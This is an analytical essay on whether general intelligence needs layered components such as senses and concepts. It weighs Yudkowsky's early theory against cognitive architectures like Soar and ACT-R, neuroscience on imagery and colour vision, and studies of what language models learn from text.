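The phrase "triangular light bulb" first calls up two concepts. The mind has to impose "triangular" on "light bulb", not the other way round, and choose which aspect of a triangle to impose. The triangle Yudkowsky pictures has a colour and a line width as well as a shape, but his mind uses only the shape, perhaps because that is what the triangular things in his experience had in common. A flat triangle conflicts with a solid light bulb, so something replaces the triangle with a pyramid. Yudkowsky guessed that the mind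 tries several concepts related to "triangle" at once and keeps the one that fits best.

Next, the visual system has to draw the pyramid. It ordinarily works from simple features up to complex ones, but here it would have to work in reverse, from "pyramid" down to edges and surfaces. The drawing causes a second conflict. The "light bulb" concept includes the knowledge that bulbs are made of glass, a glass pyramid has sharp edges, and sharp glass cuts. Yudkowsky thought this reaction needed no reasoning, since the system that notices sharp glass on the floor could also react to imagined glass. Finally, the mind rounds off the edges. To do so, it must treat sharpness as adjustable, and Yudkowsky was more interested in how the mind has this adjustment available than in why it picks it. Creating the adjustment on the spot would be much more inventive than choosing it from an existing set.

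Yudkowsky said he offered the exercise to introduce his ideas, not as evidence for them. This was wise, since people are poor at observing their own mental processes, and he had glimpsed only the two conflicts and the finished picture and guessed the steps in between. But a theory of concepts still has to explain how people do the exercise. A theory that treats "light bulb" as just a label linked to other labels has trouble even starting, because a label has no shape to change.

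### Programming a high level without the levels beneath it

Many AI programs of the twentieth century worked with labels of this kind. A *semantic network* stores knowledge as labelled points joined by labelled links, such as "butterfly – is a – insect". Yudkowsky thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to program a high-level process directly and leave out the levels that produce it in a person. He gave the example of journeys. Someone who goes from A to B and from B to C has gone from A to C. Someone who overtakes a fellow traveller on a direct road from A to B is now nearer to B than that traveller is. Such facts are endless, and the makers of a program that reasons with labels must enter either the facts or the rules behind them. A mind that can picture two dots moving along a line can work out each fact when it needs it.

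The researchers in his "artificial addition" story, who enter every sum of two 32-bit numbers separately, make the same mistake with arithmetic. At a million entries a second, they would need about 585,000 years to fill in their table of 2^32 × 2^32 sums. An adder treats each number as a row of binary digits. In each column it adds two digits and any carry from the column before, so it needs only eight cases, repeated over 32 columns, to produce every entry in the table. To add 13 and 6, it lines up 01101 and 00110. From right to left, the columns give 1, then 1, then 0 with 1 to carry, then 0 with 1 to carry, then 1, which makes 10011, or 19.

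Yudkowsky admitted that the story proves nothing about AI. He also thought it unfair to the imagined researchers, because a Martian who studied their table could work out that it was about addition. But if someone replaced every label in a semantic network with a meaningless name, he argued, nobody could tell whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair". He was probably right about the small networks that people built by hand, but relations between words carry more information than he allowed. In "Word Translation Without Parallel Data" (2017), Alexis Conneau and colleagues matched words across languages without a dictionary, using only the patterns in which words occur near one another. For pairs such as English and Spanish, they got about four in five common words right.

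Yudkowsky (2007), in *Artificial Addition*, retold the story with onlookers who each have a plan for building the machine without understanding arithmetic. One wants a machine that picks up arithmetic by reading the Web. Others propose imitating evolution, waiting for faster computers or scanning a brain. Another wants to train neural networks, so that the programs will add without their makers understanding how. Yudkowsky treated all of these as ways of avoiding the missing insight. The Web and neural-network plans together fairly describe how companies now make LLMs.

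*The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), a later LessWrong essay, tries to explain why the story aged badly. It argues that language and the ability to generalise from examples are parts of intelligence but not of arithmetic, so learning from text could be a good way to get intelligence even if it is a poor way to get addition. This seems right, but the essay's guess that Yudkowsky expected intelligence to have a simple core is hard to reconcile with the 2002 paper, where he denies that it has one.

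A simpler fault in the story is that it leaves out training as an alternative to people filling in the table or discovering the rule themselves. In "Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that learned to add hours on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it eventually got the rest right too. They examined its workings and found that it turned each number into a rotation around a circle and combined the rotations, a method none of them had given it. So Yudkowsky had good reason to say that adding well requires something beneath the labels, but in this case training supplied it.

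### Newell's complaint

Allen Newell, a founder of AI, had reached a similar view of psychology long before, in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973), a commentary on the papers at a symposium. He admired nearly all of the papers but worried that their findings didn't combine into a larger account of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and 24 either-or questions that they used experiments to settle, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel. He expected another thirty years of the same work to produce perhaps a hundred more phenomena and forty more questions, and he could not see how this would lead to a science of the mind.

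One of Newell's examples is about people who hear a different series of items in each ear. They find it easier to report everything from one ear and then everything from the other than to report the items in pairs, as they arrived. Donald Broadbent explained this by the time it takes to switch attention between ears. Hundreds of papers later, a new article explained it by how long each item has to stay in memory, and Newell was confident that this would not settle the matter either.

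Newell argued that people can do the same task by several quite different methods, depending on what they know, what they want and small details of the experiment. Psychologists were studying operations such as storing or comparing, one or two at a time, and said little about what determines which operation comes next, which Newell called the control structure. We can't predict what a program will do from a list of the things a computer can do, such as adding or printing, unless we also know their order and conditions. Without an account of the control structure, someone can always explain a result by supposing that people used another method.

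Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could write models complete enough to perform the task. They could choose one complex activity, such as chess, and explain all of it. Or they could build one program to do all their experimental tasks, taking the instructions for each as a human volunteer does. He spent much of the rest of his life on the third. His book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), based on his 1987 Harvard lectures, argued that psychology already had enough results to support a single theory of memory, learning and problem solving. He offered a program called Soar as one candidate and hoped others would offer rivals.

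Yudkowsky and Newell both wanted to consider the whole mind at once, but were unhappy with different fields. In 1973 Newell thought AI was making cumulative progress, because each new program could do what earlier ones did and more. Yudkowsky complained in 2002 that AI projects hardly ever built on each other.

### One decision in Soar

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a running program that specifies a mind's fixed parts and how they connect. John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom wrote the first version in 1982, and Laird still develops it. Its best-known rival is ACT-R, by the psychologist John Anderson. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, finds that the two have much the same structure and differ mainly in purpose. ACT-R's designers wanted above all to model human behaviour, while Soar's wanted to build capable AI agents.

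Soar keeps a description of the current situation in working memory and its skills as if-then rules in long-term memory. For example, a Soar agent might have a tap, a five-litre jug and a three-litre jug, and the goal of getting exactly one litre into a jug. This water-jug puzzle is often used to explain Soar, and *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses a version of it. Each decision the agent makes goes through five phases.

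1. *Input.* Perception puts into working memory the facts that both jugs are empty.
2. *Elaboration.* Every rule whose conditions are met takes effect, all at the same time. A rule that proposes filling any jug that isn't full applies twice, so Soar now has two possible actions, which it calls operators. Other rules can add preferences between them. As *Score* (2023) explains, this phase ends when no further rule can take effect.
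3. *Decision.* A fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects one operator.
4. *Application.* Further rules carry out the operator in working memory. If it is "fill the small jug", they record that the small jug holds three litres.
5. *Output.* Soar sends any commands to the outside world, such as an order for a robot arm to turn on the tap.

In this example, Soar gets stuck at the third phase because it has no rule for preferring one jug to the other. The Soar manual calls this an impasse and lists three kinds. Soar may have no operator to choose, it may have several and no sufficient reason to prefer one, or it may have chosen one but lack the rules to apply it. Soar responds by creating a substate, a temporary workspace that contains a description of what went wrong, and runs the same five-phase cycle there on the problem of choosing a jug.

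With suitable rules, the agent can now simulate each action in the substate. If it fills the small jug, pours it into the large one, fills the small one again and pours until the large one is full, one litre is left after four actions. Any route that begins with the large jug takes at least six. The substate therefore returns a preference for the small jug, the impasse ends, and Soar deletes the substate. Soar also records which facts led to this result and turns them into a new rule, a process called chunking. The next time both jugs are empty and the goal is one litre, the new rule supplies the preference at once.

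Soar answers Newell's complaint about control quite well. It has no separate planning program. When it gets stuck, it plans using the same cycle it uses to act, and practice makes the planning unnecessary. According to Laird, people take about 50 milliseconds to select and apply one such action.

ACT-R selects a single rule at a time and can only use what is in a small, fixed set of buffers, so it has to retrieve facts from long-term memory more often. It predicts how long each retrieval will take. In the standard version, every past use of a fact adds 1/√t to a total, where t is the number of seconds since that use, and the activation of the fact is the natural logarithm of the total. If nothing else affects the activation, retrieval time is inversely proportional to the total. If someone has used a fact only once, 100 seconds ago, the total is 0.1. If she also used it 25 seconds ago, the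 total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and she should retrieve it three times as fast. Psychologists can test predictions like this by timing people's retrievals, but they can't test Yudkowsky's account of the light bulb this way.

### Where the architectures agree

In 2017, Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom compared Soar, ACT-R and Rosenbloom's own architecture, Sigma, and proposed a "standard model of the mind", now called the Common Model of Cognition. It has five parts: perception, movement, working memory, a procedural memory for skills, and a declarative memory for facts and experiences. The parts run independently and communicate almost entirely through working memory. The whole system runs in a cycle, taking one action at a time. Planning and language have no modules of their own and have to come from long sequences of small steps.

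Some evidence from the brain suggests that this is a fair description of people. In 2021, Andrea Stocco, working with Laird, Lebiere, Rosenbloom and others, reported on brain scans of about 200 people doing seven kinds of task. The team matched each part of the Common Model to a set of brain regions and compared how well different patterns of connection explained the activity. The model's pattern did better than the alternatives they tried. Because the team chose both the regions and the alternatives, the result supports the model but doesn't prove it. Still, this is a better test than most theories of the whole mind have faced.

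Yudkowsky would probably object that the architectures commit the error he thought most damaging. Laird says that, with few exceptions, an architecture processes symbols by their form and ignores what they stand for, which sounds much like G0025. But Laird also holds that a symbol gets its meaning from how the agent derives it from perception, how it connects to other symbols and how the agent uses it. If a camera produces the "jug" symbol only when there is a jug, the symbol is more than a bare label. It still has no shape that the agent could stretch into a pyramid, and Soar's designers eventually added a separate system for spatial and visual imagery.

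Neither architecture is a seed AI. Learning adds rules and facts, but in Laird's account it can't change the modules or their connections. The agent also can't directly inspect or alter the numbers, such as activation, that govern its retrievals. It can only influence them indirectly, for example by rehearsing a fact to make it easier to recall.

### What they achieved, and what stopped them

This has been a success as psychology. ACT-R models have predicted how long people take and what mistakes they make in memory experiments, arithmetic and driving. Anderson's group also used the theory to build tutoring software that models how a pupil solves algebra problems. In 2014, John Pane and colleagues at RAND published a large randomised trial of the software in American high schools. They found no gain in the first year, but in the second the average pupil improved by about eight percentile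 points.

Soar's most impressive performance was in a military exercise in October 1997, where its agents flew simulated aircraft on a schedule of 722 missions over 48 hours. "Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation" (1999), by Randolph Jones, Laird and colleagues, describes how the agents could follow orders, talk to controllers by radio and change plans in the air. To make this possible, the team had written more than 5,000 rules, drawing on what human pilots told them. The agents would have needed additional rules to play even noughts and crosses.

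*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) says that Soar provides the fixed building blocks for agents whose abilities approach those of people. On this view, which Newell shared, an architecture produces intelligent behaviour only when it has knowledge, so a Soar agent that can only fly aircraft may have a good architecture but too little knowledge. There are other reasons why cognitive architectures have not produced a general intelligence. The 2017 proposal for the Common Model identified areas in which the model was incomplete, and building a general intelligence was never the main purpose of ACT-R.

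The appeal to missing knowledge is reasonable but a little too convenient. People aren't born knowing how to fly either, and a theory of the whole mind should explain how they learn so much with so little help. Soar's original explanation was chunking, which records conclusions the agent has already reached. *Memory As A Monadic Control Construct In Problem-Solving* recounts that Newell and his colleagues at first assumed all long-term learning occurs this way. Chunking makes the agent faster and can generalise a solution to similar cases, but it is not a method for finding new patterns in millions of pictures or sentences. Later versions of Soar added learning from reward, a store of general facts and a store of past episodes. Yudkowsky could fairly take this as support for his view that one mechanism isn't enough. It also shows that, even with a running program, it is hard to tell which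 mechanisms are missing.

### Proposals that leave more to training

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a different division of labour in "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022), in which people would choose the parts and how to connect them, and training would determine almost everything else. He listed six parts. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts how it will change, and a short-term memory stores states. A cost module measures how bad a state is for the agent, an actor proposes actions, and a configurator adjusts the other five to suit the task.

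To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module scores those states. Because all these parts are neural networks, the system can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost, and repeatedly adjust the sequence to lower it. It then performs the first action or two and plans again from what it perceives. With practice, a simpler network can learn to produce good actions straight away, which has much the same effect as chunking. The world model predicts a summary of each state rather than every pixel, leaving out details nobody could foresee, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

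The only important part of LeCun's design that is wired in and unchangeable is the part of the cost module that corresponds to pain, hunger and other basic drives. He admitted that he did not know how the configurator could learn to break a complex task into manageable subgoals. This is a large gap, because it is much the same as Newell's missing control structure. His colleagues have since built some of the other parts. In 2025, a team at Meta trained a world model called V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using the model could pick up and place objects in laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings.

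In *Towards Schema-based Learning from a Category-Theoretic Perspective*, De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) start from the position that enlarging a single undivided model can't produce general intelligence. They propose an agent with separate, reusable units of knowledge and a strict division between memory and the processes that act on it. The agent should be able to discover causes, learn hidden variables, combine actions into larger ones, form concepts and revise its goals, though they say the framework does not yet have these abilities. Because they assume the limits of undivided models at the outset, their position is no evidence for the component claim. In a companion paper, *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), they say that no formal framework exists for comparing such architectures. There is therefore no agreed way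 to decide whether LeCun's six parts are better than the Common Model's five, other than building both and comparing the results.

### Putting an LLM inside the architecture

An LLM contains a great deal of knowledge that nobody had to enter as rules, which Soar has always lacked. Laird's group has published on combining the two since 2022, according to the Soar website, and others have followed. *CogRec* (2025) combines them in a recommendation system. When the agent reaches an impasse, it sends a description of the problem to an LLM. Soar uses the advice to get past the impasse, and chunking turns the advice into a permanent rule, so the agent need not consult the LLM about that kind of case again. In *NL2GenSym*, the LLM writes Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language, a job programmers used to do.

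These systems offer a way to test Laird's explanation. If Soar mainly lacked knowledge, then Soar with a good LLM should be far more general than Soar was before, and better at some things than the LLM alone. Making recommendations and solving water-jug puzzles are much too narrow to show this. Making an LLM's advice permanent is also risky, because the LLM can be confidently wrong and chunking would turn a single bad answer into a rule that the agent applies every time.

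Most engineers have worked the other way round, starting with an LLM and adding memory stores, planners and tools to make agents that can carry out long tasks. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten older architectures with 42 modern systems or studies, most of them about LLM agents, and eight general frameworks for running such agents. They found that modern agents already have substantial parts of what the older architectures had, including memory that improves with use, recovery from failure and the learning of reusable skills. Engineers often seem to have arrived at these independently. Other combinations are still missing. For example, no system they reviewed responds to a particular kind of failure by opening a separate workspace and then turning the solution found there into a permanent skill, as Soar does.

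If builders who weren't following a theory of cognition kept adding the same parts, that is some evidence that a capable agent needs them. The evidence would be stronger if the builders had never heard of these parts, but everyone knows that people have memories and make plans, and software engineers had databases and schedulers long before LLMs. Fan and Lan also looked for the most advanced example of each mechanism rather than measuring how common it is, and they don't claim that the older mechanisms would improve a modern agent.

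## Does a mind need senses?

The parts engineers usually add to an LLM help it remember and plan. Yudkowsky put the senses beneath both abilities and criticised early AI researchers for assuming that general intelligence could do without them. He argued that a sensory modality helps thought in two ways. It finds what stays the same while the input changes, and it can run in reverse to produce imagery for the mind to reason with. He admitted that the failure of AI without senses proved little by itself, since AI without two legs had failed too. He also did not think the researchers' assumption was absurd. Our ancestors had eyes long before they could reason, so human reasoning might use the visual system only because it was already there.

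### Feature detectors and feature controllers

The simplest visual features come from comparing neighbouring inputs. Suppose a row of six light receptors reads 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. Cells in the next layer that respond to differences between neighbours will read 0, 0, 40, 0, 0, which marks an edge between the third and fourth receptors. If a cloud halves the light, all six receptor readings change, but the edge stays where it was. Later layers combine edges into surfaces and surfaces into objects. Yudkowsky called the units that do this *feature detectors*, and this part of his theory was standard neuroscience. The human eye has about 105 million receptors but only about a million fibres leading to the brain, so the summarising has to start in the eye.

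A *feature controller* would do the opposite, passing instructions down the layers, as when someone pictures the triangular light bulb. Yudkowsky expected the same circuitry to act as both detector and controller, so that a single learned pattern could recognise pyramids and draw them. Imagery of this kind lets you count the windows in your home by picturing each room, even if you never learned the number.

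Yudkowsky acknowledged that the controllers were conjecture. Neuroscientists knew that many nerve fibres run backwards through the visual system. In the cat, about a million fibres run from the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station, to the visual cortex, and about ten million run back. Brain scans had also shown activity in the primary visual cortex when people imagined things. Neither finding established that the backward fibres generate images. Yudkowsky wrote that these fibres had no standard explanation. A reader on the mailing list where he had presented the paper replied that many studies already linked some of them to the control of image contrast.

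In April 2026, Varun Wadia and colleagues published better evidence in *Science*, based on recordings from single neurons. The volunteers, according to Caltech's news report *Imagine That*, were epilepsy patients whose doctors had placed electrodes in their brains to monitor seizures. While the patients looked at pictures, the team recorded neurons in the ventral temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects. The preprint, *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects*, reports that about 80% of the visually responsive neurons used an "axis code", in which each neuron responds to one dimension along which objects vary. When the patients then imagined some of the same objects, about 40% of the neurons became active again with similar responses, and the team could reconstruct the imagined objects from this activity.

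This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted, at least for high-level features. But the patients were recalling pictures they had seen, not inventing new objects such as pyramidal light bulbs, and the team does not yet know where the signal that reactivates the neurons comes from. The match between seeing and imagining is also incomplete. An earlier study of brain activity, *Semantic and emotional content of imagined representations in human occipitotemporal cortex*, found that one region was active in both, but that there were important differences in which features of an object it represented.

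### Why the eye has three kinds of cone

Yudkowsky took his main lesson about the senses from "The Perceptual Organization of Colors" (1992) by the psychologist Roger Shepard. Human colour vision depends on three kinds of receptor, called cones, and Shepard asked why there are three and not two or four. Every surface reflects some fraction of the light at each wavelength. Describing these fractions could in principle take an unlimited number of quantities, but about five to seven are enough for natural surfaces. An eye would therefore need more than three kinds of cone to distinguish all natural surfaces. Because we have only three, some surfaces that reflect light differently look the same colour to us.

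Shepard considered a different task, seeing a surface as the same colour at different times of day. The light reaching the eye is the light falling on the surface multiplied, at each wavelength, by the fraction the surface reflects. Suppose, for simplicity, there are only three bands of wavelength, long, medium and short. Midday light has strengths of 100, 100 and 100, and sunset light has 150, 100 and 50. A grey card reflects 40% of each band, so at sunset it sends 60, 40 and 20 to the eye. An orange card that reflects 60%, 40% and 20% sends the same light at midday. The light reaching the eye is therefore not enough to tell the two cases apart. If the brain can estimate the sunset light, it can divide 60 by 150, 40 by 100 and 20 by 50, get 0.4 each time, and see grey.

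The number of kinds of cone needed for this correction depends on how many ways the light can vary. In 1964, Deane Judd and colleagues published an analysis of 622 measurements of daylight in different weather and at different times of day. They found that three quantities described nearly all the variation. One was overall brightness. Another ran from the yellow of direct sunlight to the blue of skylight in the shade, and the third ran from red to green, depending on the height of the sun and the water vapour in the air. Two kinds of cone would give the brain only two readings of a light that can change in three independent ways. On Shepard's account, three kinds are enough to keep a surface's colour constant.

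Yudkowsky overstated the case when he called three kinds of cone "the exact number required" for colour constancy. Laurence Maloney and Brian Wandell showed in 1986 that, in a simple model, correcting exactly for the lighting requires more kinds of receptor than there are dimensions of surface colour. Three kinds of cone could correct perfectly only if surfaces varied along two dimensions. Real surfaces vary along more, so human colour constancy can only be approximate. Dogs and most other mammals live under the same daylight with two kinds of cone, and many birds have four. Some biologists think our ancestors' third cone spread because it helped them find ripe fruit or young leaves.

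Still, Yudkowsky's lesson doesn't depend on the number three. He concluded that modalities are "about invariants and not just regularities", meaning that they mainly preserve a thing's identity while its appearance changes. If you tilt a chess pawn, the signals from your eye change, but you still see the same pawn. Recognising that two different butterflies belong to one kind depends on concepts instead.

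### A sense for computer code

Yudkowsky suggested starting an AI in simple virtual worlds, with a sense designed for each, rather than giving it human vision, which he thought too complicated and poorly suited to a program's surroundings. The easiest world would contain colliding billiard balls, followed by a Go board of 100 by 100 points, and then computer code. The AI would receive accurate data about these worlds directly, instead of having to work out the shape of solid objects from patterns of light.

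People have no sense for code, so programmers have to reason their way through it. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with such a sense might program better than people even if its general intelligence was fairly primitive. To decide which features the sense should detect, he would ask what would make two programs for the Fibonacci sequence look like the same piece of code.

In the sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. To find a number, a recursive program runs itself on each of the previous two, and those runs do the same until they reach 0 or 1. An iterative program starts with 0 and 1 and adds them repeatedly, keeping only the latest two numbers. Counting from zero, the recursive program runs 15 times to find the fifth number, while the iterative one does four additions. For the thirtieth, the recursive program runs 2,692,537 times, and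 the iterative one does 29 additions.

Computer scientists would say these are different algorithms for the same function, and a programmer needs to notice the difference. A useful sense for code should therefore detect both the shared result and the different methods, much as we see that the pawn is the same but has tilted.

No sense for code could work on every program. Turing's proof about programs that never stop implies that no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they do the same thing. Yudkowsky did not want a sense that worked equally well on all programs anyway. Apart from its receptors, human vision works only on the kinds of picture that the world tends to produce, and would be little use on random dots. In a LessWrong discussion called *sensory modality for code*, one commenter said that a sense for code would discard most of its input, like a visual system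 that reduces a video to the positions of the objects in it.

LLMs now write a lot of code, although nobody designed a sense for it. Recognising the two Fibonacci programs is a weak test of an LLM, since both appear in many textbooks. Anjiang Wei and colleagues used a harder test in "EquiBench" (2025), where 19 LLMs judged whether pairs of programs always gave the same output. In the two hardest categories, the best scores were 63.8% and 76.2%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the models often relied on how similar the programs looked. Newer models are better programmers and would probably score higher. But the 2025 models could write useful programs even though they lacked a reliable form of the ability Yudkowsky considered central.

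### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

A mind without senses also needs a way to give its words meaning. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, called this the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead only to more unknown characters, so the learner could discover which characters go together but never what any of them is about. Someone who already speaks English might eventually decipher the dictionary, because she knows what English words refer to. Harnad thought that a program that only manipulates symbols is in the first learner's position.

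Harnad proposed connecting some words to the world through the senses and using those words to define the others. If you can recognise horses and stripes, you can recognise your first zebra after hearing that it looks like a striped horse. In 2016, Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues calculated that about 1% of the words in a dictionary are enough to define all the rest. So even if Harnad is right, a mind might need direct experience for only a small part of its vocabulary.

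Yudkowsky thought that many researchers worked backwards, designing symbols first and then looking for a way to attach them to a camera. He proposed that symbols are made of the kind of learned pattern that can both recognise a pyramid and draw one. While editing the paper, he discovered that the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou had published much the same idea in 1999, and gave him full credit.

### Do people reason with pictures?

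In 1978, Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues ran the best-known test of the idea that people reason with imagery. They asked volunteers to memorise a map of an imaginary island with landmarks such as a hut, a well and a lake. The volunteers then pictured the map and moved their attention from one landmark to another. The further apart the landmarks were, the longer this took, as if the volunteers were scanning a real picture.

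The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn disagreed, arguing that people know it takes longer to cover a greater distance and that the instructions encouraged them to act this out. The knowledge itself could be stored as descriptions, such as "the well is north of the hut", with nothing resembling a picture. The dispute is hard to settle by timing people, because either kind of storage can produce the same times.

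An effect that volunteers do not know about would be better evidence. If you look alternately at green horizontal bars and red vertical bars for a while, the white gaps between black horizontal bars will later look slightly red, and those between vertical bars slightly green. Ronald Finke and Marty Schmidt reported in 1977 that people could produce a weaker version of this effect by imagining the bars. Yudkowsky argued that typical volunteers could not fake the effect because they would not know about it. Other researchers disputed the finding. Wadia's recordings are stronger evidence that imagining uses the visual system, but Pylyshyn's followers can still reply that the images may accompany the reasoning without contributing to it.

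People with *aphantasia*, who report no mental imagery, offer a way to test this reply. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) puts them at 1–4% of the population and cites studies in which they do almost as well as other people on tasks that supposedly require imagery. They often say they use words instead. They might still have images without being conscious of them, but a 2018 experiment by Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson makes this less likely. When each eye sees a different pattern, people are usually aware of only one at a time, and imagining a pattern beforehand makes them more likely to see that one. In 15 people with aphantasia, trying to imagine a pattern had no such effect.

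This is fairly good evidence that a person can think well without picture-like imagery. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's theory as a whole, because people with aphantasia may still have spatial imagery, a sense of where things are and how they would move that doesn't include colour or surface detail. Tasks such as mental rotation may need only this. Most people with aphantasia have also been able to see all their lives, so sight could have shaped their concepts even if they can't call up a picture.

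### Colour without sight

People blind from birth provide a stricter test, since none of their other senses detects colour. In "Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults" (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind volunteers were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas or two stop signs are more likely to match in colour than two cars, gave similar explanations, and made similar judgments about invented objects. This is nearly the reverse of what the philosopher John Locke supposed, which was that people born blind could learn isolated facts about colour but would not understand it. The blind volunteers must have learned much of what they understood about colour through language.

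A text-only LLM is a more extreme case, because it has no senses to ground any of its words. Even so, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) found that such models learn something about how colours are related. The study compared the models' internal representations of colour words with CIELAB, a map of colours in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look to people. If orange is nearer to red than to blue on the map, the same should be true in the model's representations. The representations partly matched the map, and larger models matched it better than smaller ones. BERT, an early language model, did markedly better than a method based on counts of which words occur together.

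Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something similar for geography in "Language Models Represent Space and Time" (2023). They gave place names to Llama 2, an LLM trained on text, and fitted a simple formula to estimate each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity. For the largest version of the model, the formula explained about 91% of the variation in the locations of places that were not used to fit it.

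These results count against the view that a mind needs its own eyes to learn the structure of what eyes perceive. But most of the people who wrote the models' training text could see, and they wrote about orange sunsets and towns north of the river. The models therefore learned from other people's senses, as blind people partly do when they learn about colour.

### Drawing with words, and looking at pictures

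Imagining a new shape and recognising what it looks like is harder than knowing that orange is close to red. McCarty and Morales tested this kind of imagination with a task from human research. In one example, the solver imagines a capital D, rotates it 90 degrees to the left and attaches a capital J to the bottom, which produces a shape like an umbrella. The researchers used 12 puzzles from the original research and wrote 48 new ones whose answers the models could not have memorised. A hundred people each heard 15 puzzles and answered without drawing anything, while the models received the puzzles as text. Separate volunteers and the researchers rated how well each answer fitted the intended picture, from 1 to 5.

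People averaged 2.85, OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 3.35 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.65. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.13, and McCarty and Morales count it among the models that beat people, although its p-value of 0.0067 is above their significance threshold of 0.0028. The only participant with the lowest possible score on a questionnaire about the vividness of mental imagery ranked fifth among the hundred people.

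Two of the findings suggest that the models worked by reasoning in words. GPT-5's average rose from 2.04 to 2.53, 2.97 and 3.35 as the researchers let it reason for longer. When they had o3 generate a picture at each step, its average fell from 3.13 to 2.77. The pictures should have helped if the models needed something like them, though the image generator may have drawn the wrong shapes. Yudkowsky had allowed for such cases when he wrote that people sometimes use slow, abstract deliberation on problems for which they lack a suitable sense.

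The experiment doesn't show that text alone is enough, because developers had also trained the leading models on images. The closest test compares Qwen 3, trained on text, with Qwen 3 VL, which also accepts images. Qwen 3 averaged 1.58 and Qwen 3 VL averaged 1.99, both far below people, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

Models trained on images can do surprisingly badly on visual tasks. BabyVision, a benchmark published in January 2026, has 388 visual problems chosen to need little language. Adults averaged 94.1%, while Gemini 3 Pro, the model that had outscored people at imagining letters, got 49.7% and did worse than six-year-olds. Later models may well have closed some of the gap, but these results show that a model can be good at visual puzzles described in words and still do poorly when the puzzles are pictures.

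Stephanie Fu and colleagues found a likely reason in "Hidden in plain sight" (2025). Models of this kind usually have one network that processes images and passes its results to an LLM. On tasks such as judging which of two points is nearer, the researchers got much better answers by reading them directly from the image network than by asking the whole model. The image network had extracted the information, but the LLM used it poorly. Yudkowsky had criticised a similar fault in older AI designs, whose sensory systems were only loosely connected to the part that reasoned.

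### Does text count as a sense?

Text is an input, like light, so the more exact question is whether the part of an LLM that processes text is a modality. Yudkowsky's paper suggests two tests, which give different answers. If we go by what a modality does, an LLM seems to qualify, because it turns tokens into layers of increasingly abstract features, some of which stay the same when the wording or even the language changes.

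"Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024), by Adly Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the Golden Gate Bridge came up in text in several languages or appeared in a picture. When the researchers turned the feature up, the model brought up the bridge constantly and even claimed to be it. The same feature could both detect the bridge and make the model write about it, which is what Yudkowsky expected of a controller.

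The other way to decide is by where the complexity comes from. Yudkowsky defined an AI's modality level as complexity that programmers know in advance and specify directly. An LLM doesn't meet this definition, since it learns its features in training. But what a modality does seems the better guide, because Yudkowsky accepted that experience helps wire the human senses, and the rewired ferrets show how large its role can be. If we accept text processing as a modality because of what it does, LLMs support the component claim but count against the knowledge claim, because nobody had to work out the features beforehand.

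How much an LLM can learn from text depends on what the text is about. When an LLM reads a computer program, it has the whole program in front of it, as Yudkowsky wanted for his young AI, but when it reads about a sunset, it has only the details the writer chose to include.

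## How does a mind form and use categories?

The senses may be enough to show that a tilted pawn is the same pawn, but recognising a piece from another chess set as a pawn requires a concept, because the two pawns may differ in size, colour and shape. Yudkowsky wanted more from concepts than most psychologists, who had mainly asked how people decide what belongs to a category.

### Definitions and degrees

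On the oldest account, the *classical view*, a concept is a definition, a list of conditions that are each necessary for membership and together sufficient. A triangle, for example, is a closed flat figure with three straight sides. Anything that meets all these conditions is a triangle, and no triangle is a better example than another. Combining concepts is also simple, since red triangles are just the things that meet the conditions for both "red" and "triangle".

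Most everyday categories are hard to treat this way. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein could find no feature that all games share, only overlapping resemblances like those within a family. In "Family Resemblances" (1975), the American psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis tested this idea. They took 20 members of each of six categories, such as fruit, vehicles and furniture, and asked 400 students to list the attributes of six items each, with a minute and a half per item. They scored each attribute by the number of category members that had it, then added up the scores of each member's attributes, so an attribute shared by 15 fruits added 15 to each of their totals.

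These totals correlated closely with other people's judgments of how typical the items were, at 0.84 to 0.94 across the six categories, where 1 would be a perfect match. The five most typical fruits had 16 attributes in common, and the five least typical had none. If people understood "fruit" through a definition, the definition's conditions should appear on every list.

People may not write down definitions when they have only 90 seconds. Typicality doesn't rule definitions out either, because Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate 3 as a better odd number than 447, although they know exactly what makes a number odd. The stronger evidence against definitions is that people waver over whether some things belong to a category at all, as they don't over whether 447 is odd. In 1978, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked 30 people whether a pumpkin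 is a fruit. Sixteen said yes and 14 said no, and a month later eight of them had changed their minds.

### An average, or a crowd of examples?

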